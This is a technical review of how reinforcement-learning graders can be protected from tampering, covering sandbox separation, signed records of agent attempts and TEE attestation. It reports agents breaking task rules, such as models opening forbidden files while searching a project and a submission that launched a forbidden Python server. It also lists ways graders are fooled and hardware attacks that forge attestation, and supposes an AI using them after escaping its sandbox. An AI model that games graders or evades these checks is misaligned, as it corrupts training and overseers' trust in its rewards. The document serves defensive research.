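*Train What You Deploy* describes two ways of grading that differ in how much they separate the grader from the agent. In one, used for command-line tasks from a TMax collection, the training system waits until the agent exits, then puts a hidden test into the agent's sandbox, runs it and deletes it, so the agent can't read the test during its attempt.

However, the agent had root access to that sandbox. Any changes it made there, perhaps to Python or the testing tool, are still in place when the hidden test runs. The paper also concludes that the agent can't train against a grader it can't observe. This is too strong, since a policy in reinforcement learning always trains against the grader's scores.

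For repository tasks, the same pipeline extracts the agent's edits and applies them to a second sandbox created from the original image. It transfers only the edits, so any tools the agent altered stay in the first sandbox. This is the safer method, and it works well for something like a date parser, which is easy to move as a set of edits. But a command-line task might end with a running service or a reconfigured system, which is much harder to reproduce in a second sandbox.

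#### Grading in a sandbox that nobody trusts

The Avalon-M1 agents also had root access, and Zarov and colleagues decided to trust nothing inside the sandbox. They trust the servers outside it and its gVisor kernel, which isolates the sandbox from the host. Reference answers stay on an outside server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only for grading, as in the TMax protocol. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the network rules.

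The main addition is an outside check for altered tools. At the start, a server lists the programs and input files that grading will use and when each last changed. It compares this list with a new one before giving credit. The agent can't set the clock, so it can't disguise a replaced file by giving it an old change time.

The researchers acknowledge that, because programs inside the sandbox produce the list, an agent could hide its changes by replacing several of those programs in a co-ordinated way. They haven't seen this in any rollout. They considered hashing the checking programs but rejected the idea as circular, because other programs in the same sandbox would compute the hash. Measured boot avoids this circularity, but it would miss changes the agent made after boot.

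They also decided against building and grading on the server that holds the reference answers. This would have made tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but it would have run the policy's code next to the answers, on a machine that all attempts shared. Using a new machine for each grading would avoid this but add some start-up time. It still wouldn't catch a table of stored answers, because the table would be copied over with the program.

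Stricter grading can also cause errors. Some of the new checks blocked legitimate programs, and Zarov and colleagues point out that training treats a wrongly assigned score of zero as a real failure. They therefore test each check on real rollouts and make it possible to reconsider a block.

### A signed record of the whole attempt

A grader that reads only the final state can miss that the agent broke a rule, even if it is perfectly separated from the model. Ghosh's signed record of the agent's work addresses this in five steps.

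1. The agent, the signer and the services that the task needs run in separate containers. The signer and its key are on a network that the agent can't reach.
2. Each command passes through the software that runs the attempt. The signer records the command before it runs, and afterwards adds its output, its exit code and hashes of the agent's files.
3. A gateway signs every network request and forwards none of them outside. A packet filter blocks all other routes.
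4. A small monitoring program reports whenever anyone opens a forbidden file. It relies on notifications from the kernel, so it makes no difference how the agent phrased its command.
5. After the attempt, a grader with no network access checks the signatures and judges each requirement separately. The reward is 1 only if the agent met them all.

The grader never treats the agent's account of its work as evidence. If the agent reports that the tests passed, the grader checks this claim against the recorded test run and reruns the visible tests.

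#### Testing the grader with scripted cheats

Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs honest solutions and deliberate cheats through the same recording system. Every honest solution must score 1 and every cheat must score 0. The three released tasks come with four honest solutions and 40 scripted cheats of eight kinds, including false reports, faked test runs and attempts to smuggle out a secret. Most of the cheats complete the task honestly except for one violation, so a score of 0 shows that the grader caught that violation.

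Trial runs and a hostile review still found flaws in the grading. A file in the agent's folder could run in place of the testing tool and print a passing result. Submitted code could search for the hidden test cases while the grader was running it, so Ghosh moved that code into a bare sandbox where only root can see anything outside. A disguised copy of a secret also earned a reward of 1, and some honest work earned 0. Ghosh fixed each flaw, added a scripted cheating attempt or another test to cover it, and released a new version of the task.

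#### A broken rule that the final state doesn't show

In one task, an agent has to replace a leaked credential without opening two locations that hold other services' secrets. Ghosh ran Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on it eight times each. Haiku opened a forbidden file in seven attempts, Sonnet in three and Opus in one, for a total of 11 out of 24.

The agents that opened the forbidden file usually did so by searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key. Some removed the file from the search results, but they had already opened it. A grader that checked only the final state would have found the key correctly replaced.

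Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions, repeating the limit and explaining that it applied to searches no matter how the agent filtered the results. None of the next 24 attempts opened a forbidden file, and the number that earned full reward rose from 11 to 23. The experiment can't show whether the reminder or the clearer wording caused the improvement. With only eight attempts per model, the improvement is statistically significant for Haiku and for all three models together, but not for Sonnet or Opus alone.

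#### What the 127 clean attempts are worth

Ghosh also reports that the grader never rewarded a shortcut in 127 attempts by Opus 5.5 on eight hardened tasks. This is encouraging, but if rewarded shortcuts occurred at random in 2.3% of attempts, 127 attempts would still contain none about one time in 20. A training run with a million rollouts would include more than 2,000 rewarded shortcuts even at a tenth of that rate. Ghosh tested finished models and warns that a policy trained against these graders may find holes that ordinary attempts don't.

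According to the paper, the system can also miss a secret that the agent encrypts, and it checks only certain lines of the agent's report. The paper also describes a released task in which a program that handles one particular pair of inputs as a special case can still earn a reward of 1.

Ghosh works at Cygnux Labs, which offers 18 further tasks to companies under a commercial licence and so benefits if the method looks reliable. The code and three tasks are public, so outsiders can test those graders. They need to ask for access to test the graders for seven of the eight tasks used in the 127 attempts.

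The paper doesn't describe a hardware root of trust for the signer or mention a TPM, TEE or attestation. The agent can't reach the signing key over the network, but containers on one machine share a kernel, so the agent might be able to reach the key by exploiting a kernel bug.

### Proving the separation to someone else

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its policy never saw the date parser's 20 hidden tests. An attestation report from the grader can't confirm this, because leaking the tests would not change the launch digest. The regulator also needs evidence about the sandbox, including its starting image and everything that entered it during the attempt.

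The order of events also matters. One possible design would encrypt the tests and release the key only to an attested grader, and only after an independent log has received a hash of the policy's final repository. The log would then show that the policy finished before that grader could read the tests. The regulator would still have to rule out a leak during an earlier attempt or from whoever wrote the tests.

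Separation can also fail when the grader is running the approved code. In the Avalon-M1 run, one task asked for a database server written in Rust, and an agent submitted a Rust program that started a server written in Python. A restricted environment should have prevented this, but it had never worked, and the grader had silently fallen back to running submissions with full access. If that grader had been running in an attested virtual machine, its launch digest would still have matched the approved value, because the fallback was part of the approved code.

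When the restricted environment fails, Zarov and colleagues now report the failure alongside the result. They still grade, because if they refused, an agent could disable the environment to avoid a bad score. An attested grader could include the environment's status in the hash that binds each reward to its inputs, so an auditor could see which rewards it had computed without the restrictions.

Attestation could also help Ghosh's system. If the signer and the recording software that feeds it ran in a confidential virtual machine separate from the agent's, the host's administrator could not read the signing key, and an auditor could check which recording software had used the key. The program that watches for forbidden files would be harder to protect because it runs in the agent's container.

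No published reinforcement learning run appears to have used a grader in an attested TEE, although a company could be doing this privately. Among the closest examples, Jin and colleagues attested a guardrail for a finished agent and Bicakci proposed an attested scorer for grant applications, but neither system trains a model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) covers training, using a TEE to hold the optimizer and recheck some of an untrusted GPU's work, but its purpose is to keep training data private. The distributed training in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* rewards programs for passing tests, but its check on rollouts doesn't cover the grader.

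*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that trusted execution environments (TEEs) could in principle protect a model throughout its life, including the later stages of training, but that they are easier to use for running a finished model. A developer worried only about cheating by the model it is training has little reason to be the first to use TEEs in training, because running the grader on a separate machine and hiding the tests is cheaper and stops more of the cheating. Demand for TEEs is more likely to come from a customer or regulator who can't inspect the developer's machines.

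## Who still has to be trusted

A regulator who accepts an attestation report instead of inspecting the machine still has to trust the people who designed the processor, wrote its firmware and reviewed the grader, as well as anyone with a key to the server room. The table shows what could go wrong if any of them were dishonest, careless or hacked.

| Party | What its failure could let pass | Who might notice |
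|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and manufacturer | A hidden way into every TEE on that chip | Outside researchers, perhaps years later |
| Holder of the root signing keys | Certificates for processors that don't exist | Someone with a list of the real ones |
| Firmware authors | Altered memory or forged reports | Outside researchers, after which verifiers can require a fixed version |
| Reviewers who publish reference values | An approved grader with a loophole or backdoor | A second reviewer who can read the source |
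| Compiler | A program that doesn't match its source | Someone who builds the source with an unrelated compiler and compares the results |
| Verifier | Any grader at all | A second verifier, if somebody kept the evidence |
| Anyone with physical access | Forged reports that look genuine | Guards, cameras or an inspector |

In most of these cases the report itself would look normal.

### The chip maker

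Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in AMD, which makes the chips, writes the firmware, holds the root keys and issues the certificates. This is usually a good trade for a developer worried about its own staff, because an attacker who could corrupt AMD's manufacturing would probably choose more valuable targets than the reward for a coding task. A government checking a developer in a rival country might disagree, particularly if the chip maker is in that country too.

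AMD uses its master key only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family, and that key signs the certificates of individual chips. Someone who stole an intermediate key could certify an ordinary program as a genuine AMD processor. A company that had recorded its processors' identifiers would reject any identifier not on its list, but the thief could copy a listed identifier into the false certificate.

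Chip makers may also keep copies of each processor's secrets. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" do, so a government could force them to hand over a particular machine's key. The author acknowledges that this is speculation. If a government did this under a secrecy order, neither the developer nor the regulator would find out.

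Firmware bugs are a more ordinary problem and can affect several manufacturers at once. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* described two flaws in the reference code that an industry body publishes for TPM makers. An attacker with administrator rights could use them to falsify a TPM's attestation keys. An insider could then make a grading machine with measured boot report the approved software while running something else. Intel researchers found the flaws, and AMD began sending fixed firmware to computer makers in May. The processors AMD lists are mostly for desktops and laptops, but any TPM built from the affected code could have the same problem.

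### The people who vouch for the software

Reviewers of a grader can make mistakes or take bribes, but a second reviewer can catch either if the developer lets more than one outsider read the source. But on a rented machine, some of the measured software belongs to the cloud provider. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines run, but not its source code. Microsoft has published the source of the layer beneath its customers' virtual machines, but offers no way to confirm that the running program was built from it. Even a reviewer who has read the whole grader still has to trust the provider about what this software does.

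A corrupted compiler is harder to notice, because the source looks fine and reproducible builds still match if everyone used that compiler. Two unrelated compilers produce different files from the same source, so comparing hashes doesn't help. The reviewer would have to run both versions on the same rollouts and compare the rewards, which could still miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare input. This indirect attack seems an unlikely first choice for corrupting a reward.

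The verifier is a more tempting target, and some customers use one run by the company that houses the machine. The same essay describes Microsoft's hosted service as a proprietary black box whose signed verdict the customer has to accept. A regulator should therefore require the original report, event log and certificates as well as the verdict. A second verifier could then repeat the check months later with little effort, if someone also recorded which nonce the first verifier sent and when.

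Even an honest verifier can be fooled if it trusts a downloaded copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one and sign everything else to match. Asad and colleagues warn that the verifier should compare the certificate with a copy it already holds.

### Anyone who can open the machine

SEV-SNP's security depends on the company that houses the hardware not attacking it physically. Asad and colleagues point out that in a cloud, this is usually the same company whose hypervisor is assumed to be hostile under the design. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a physical attack costs little.

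Each attack in the table uses a small device that someone fits to the server's memory. The Hacker News (2025) gives the costs for WireTap and Battering RAM. The other figures come from Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026).

| Attack | What it broke | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Attestation on Intel SGX servers with older DDR4 memory | About $1,000 |
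| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected memory in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, also with DDR4 | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, and secrets inside AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Memory integrity in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5, and TDX attestation | $159 in parts |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacks are also quick, taking about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap, according to the Ritual engineer's essay.

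Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust rating. With that key, they could sign a report on any computer, even one with no TEE. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA GPU attestation as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without protection. They didn't have to break the GPU because NVIDIA's scheme uses the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains. A developer could exploit this to score rollouts with a doctored reward model on an ordinary GPU while sending a regulator valid-looking reports for the approved one.

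Researchers extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. A grader that signs rewards with a key in its own memory would be vulnerable to the same attack.

DDRop doesn't need a stolen key. In one test on Intel TDX, a virtual machine controlled by the researchers obtained a report containing the launch measurement of a different, legitimate virtual machine. The processor had signed the report, so there was no leaked key to revoke. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop device was the first of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it. The $159 cost excludes labour and research, and assumes a batch of ten. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, but needs physical access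 to the machine only once.

The vendors don't plan to repair this kind of weakness in current processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a processor update can't change the memory encryption. According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix needs new hardware, and Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks, partly because it was slow.

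Excluding physical attacks is defensible if the customer fears hackers, who rarely get near a guarded server. It is a serious gap for a regulator checking a developer that owns the server, because a company that can pay for a large training run can afford the $1,000 of equipment such an attack needs.

### A root secret that software could extract

AMD's answer to firmware bugs is the versioned signing key described earlier. Every processor contains a root secret, which can be written as $s_{255}$, and hashing it repeatedly gives a secret for each lower version number:

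$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware with version number 9 gets a signing key made from $s_9$. A thief who steals $s_9$ can hash it to get $s_8$, but can't reverse the hash to get $s_{10}$. If AMD finds a flaw in version 9 and fixes it in version 10, verifiers can demand a signature from version 10's key, and everything stolen from version 9 becomes worthless. (The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware, each with its own version number.)

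All of this depends on nobody learning the secret $s_{255}$. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host, including its firmware, but not physical access. With the secret, the attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version on that processor.

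AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published in May, says that firmware updates have prevented the first stage of the attack since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, which extracts the secret, AMD replied that its expert didn't believe any action was necessary, because the second stage depends on the first.

This reply isn't convincing. Someone who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware, because the processor's permanent start-up code doesn't block older versions. The 2021 fix therefore relied on versioned keys to let a verifier detect the old firmware, but an attacker who has the root secret can produce the key for any version. Shen and Qin suggest changes to the start-up code and the way the chip stores its secrets, but most of these would help only future processors.

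A verifier can't detect the forgery, because a fully patched Milan processor would produce the same signature. The safest response is to stop accepting reports from Milan processors. Since each processor family has its own intermediate key, a verifier should be able to reject the whole family without affecting newer ones.

Newer processors have had their own failures. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory, let it forge attestation reports and worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes together with version values for attestation. Versioned keys let a verifier refuse machines that haven't installed those fixes.

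In September, however, *Mior* (2026) described a different software-only attack through the same part of the processor that also produces forged reports. *SKYFALL* describes another flaw that lets a host's administrator read data from protected virtual machines, which could include a grader's private key. An insider who finds such a flaw before AMD does can forge rewards until someone else finds it.

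AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the secure processor. AMD released a firmware fix for its main server lines in November and December 2025, at least eight months before publishing the problem, and assigned a bit in the platform information that verifiers can check for the fix. It also added a start-up memory check after an earlier attack called BadRAM, although Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM can evade such checks.

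### Revoking a key after it leaks

AMD publishes a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. The list works only if someone reports that a key was stolen, as researchers do but a malicious insider won't. *TEE Anchor* adds that the vendor may take time to update its list, so it lets the organisation that owns a machine revoke its own certificate for that machine without waiting for the vendor.

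If a grading machine's key leaked sometime in March, the developer can revoke it but still can't tell from the signatures which of that month's reports are genuine. An outside log would help, because reports logged before the leak remain credible even after the key is revoked. If nobody knows when the key leaked, regrading the stored repositories is safer.

### Using two vendors side by side

A developer could grade every rollout on both an AMD machine and an Intel machine and accept a reward only if the results match. An attacker would then have to break both machines. If there were an independent 10% chance of a working attack against each, the chance of working attacks against both would be 1%. For the date parser, this would take another 36 seconds of computing, which the second machine can do in parallel.

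The two chances aren't independent, though. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, because the two companies made similar compromises to encrypt large amounts of memory quickly. Manufacturers can also share code, as the TPM flaws showed. If both machines run a reward model on NVIDIA GPUs, they also both depend on NVIDIA. A second vendor is most useful against flaws in one company's design, such as Fabricked or the Milan extraction.

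According to the Ritual engineer's essay, adding independent operators strengthens integrity, because one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result, but weakens secrecy, because any one of them can leak. If two machines hold the 20 hidden tests, an attacker can target whichever machine is easier to break, and a policy that learns the tests can earn the same undeserved reward from both.

Timing-dependent tests and hardware differences will sometimes make the machines disagree even when neither has been tampered with, so the comparison also needs a rule for handling disagreements. If the training software drops every rollout on which the machines disagree, an intruder who controls one machine can remove successful rollouts by reporting them as failures. A third machine, preferably one that a different team runs, could break the tie.

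### Endorsing the machine's location or owner

A processor's report doesn't show who can open the server, so several schemes add a statement from a party that should know. *TEE Anchor* compares four of these schemes.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, by signing the processor's identifier | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner, in the same way | SGX and TDX |
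| AMD's VLEK | AMD, through a signing key it issues to a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM linked to the TEE | Machines with a suitable physical or virtual TPM |

*TEE Anchor* adds only about 5 milliseconds to verification, but getting a quote from a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Using a TPM also means trusting one more component that can have bugs.

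An intruder who steals an attestation key from a server in a private laboratory can forge a report that the approved grader ran, but the report will still identify the laboratory's processor. A verifier that accepts only processors endorsed by the developer's organisation will reject the report. Reports signed with a VLEK omit the processor's identifier but show which cloud provider received the key.

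An endorsement doesn't help if the attack happens on an endorsed machine. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers. A software-only attack doesn't move the machine, so the endorsement of its location stays accurate. The provider's key (VLEK) may not help with Milan processors either. Shen and Qin explain that each processor receives it through a channel protected by the processor's own key, so someone with the root secret could presumably get both keys.

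Not all cloud providers offer such statements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Microsoft signed one for its confidential virtual machines in 2026, while Google was reportedly still working on its own. Anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an attestation that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro enclaves, but the enclaves don't encrypt memory the way TDX and SEV-SNP do.

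### How much this matters for each adversary

A policy confined to a sandbox can't fit a device to the server's memory and lacks the control over the host that the software attacks require. A developer worried only about its policy can therefore mostly ignore the failures in this section, unless the policy escapes the sandbox. An AI system with administrator rights could use a software-only attack without anyone's help. It would need a human accomplice for DDRop, but only to fit the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that somebody could even do this before the server is delivered.

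The best measures against a remote intruder are to install firmware updates promptly, require recent version numbers and retire Milan processors from grading. Protecting against physical insiders requires ordinary security. DDRop requires both access to the server rack and control of the server's software, so a developer could make sure that no one person has both. A technician and an administrator could still conspire, but each would have to trust the other.

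Endorsement and its source both matter most when the developer is the suspect. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the roles of running a chip, securing it and controlling the data. A developer that grades its own model on its own servers both runs the chip and controls the data. If it also endorses the servers, the regulator learns only that the company under investigation possesses them.

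### What outside custody would change

If the developer rented the grading machines from a cloud provider, it would have no physical access to them. If it rented only confidential virtual machines, it also wouldn't control the hypervisor or the host's firmware, so it couldn't carry out DDRop or the Milan extraction without help from the provider's staff. Renting whole servers gives weaker protection, because the customer may then control the host's software.

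The regulator would have to trust the cloud provider instead of the developer. A large provider has good reason not to fake evidence for one developer, because it could lose many other customers if it were caught. But some providers train their own models, and others may have invested in the developer. For a company like Google, which does both, an endorsement from its cloud division would be only slightly better than one from its AI division.

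An independent auditor could house the grading machines. This would be fairly practical for the date parser, because grading it needs only ordinary processors and takes a small part of each attempt's time. The auditor could also hold the hidden tests, so that the developer couldn't leak them to the policy. However, every repository would have to leave the developer's network, and grading with a large reward model would require expensive GPUs. The developer might also worry about theft of the reward model's weights, which would be a good reason to want a TEE on the auditor's machines.

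An auditor that can see everything may not need a TEE. It can regrade a random sample of rollouts on its own computer, and the regulator then doesn't have to trust the chip maker's attestation keys.

#### Inspecting machines that the developer keeps

A regulator might prefer to leave the machines where they are and send inspectors. An inspector who opens a server can find a DDRop device if it is in place at the time. After a TEE.fail attack, though, the developer can remove the device and keep using the stolen key for months. Surprise visits halfway through a training run could therefore find nothing even if every attestation report was false.

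The inspection should begin before the machine computes its first reward. On an Intel machine, an inspector could examine the hardware and watch a factory reset. The reset changes the identifier that Intel's ownership endorsements use, so endorsements of the old identity no longer apply. The inspector could then endorse the new identity, seal the case and leave a camera running. A factory reset wouldn't change the root secret built into an AMD processor, so it would be safer to install new processors that the inspector had bought from an unrelated supplier.

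Proof of Cloud is an early form of outside inspection in which human witnesses confirm that particular processors are under a particular provider's control. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the method doesn't scale well because someone has to check every processor, and continuous monitoring was still only planned. Witnesses could feasibly check a few dozen grading machines, but not a cluster with tens of thousands of processors.

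The weight update is harder to secure than the grading. Even if an auditor took custody of every grader, the developer would still control the training cluster and could discard the auditor's rewards and use its own. To rule this out, the regulator would have to house or seal at least the machine that checks the signed rewards and calculates the advantages, and then recompute a sample of the updates on hardware the developer has never touched.
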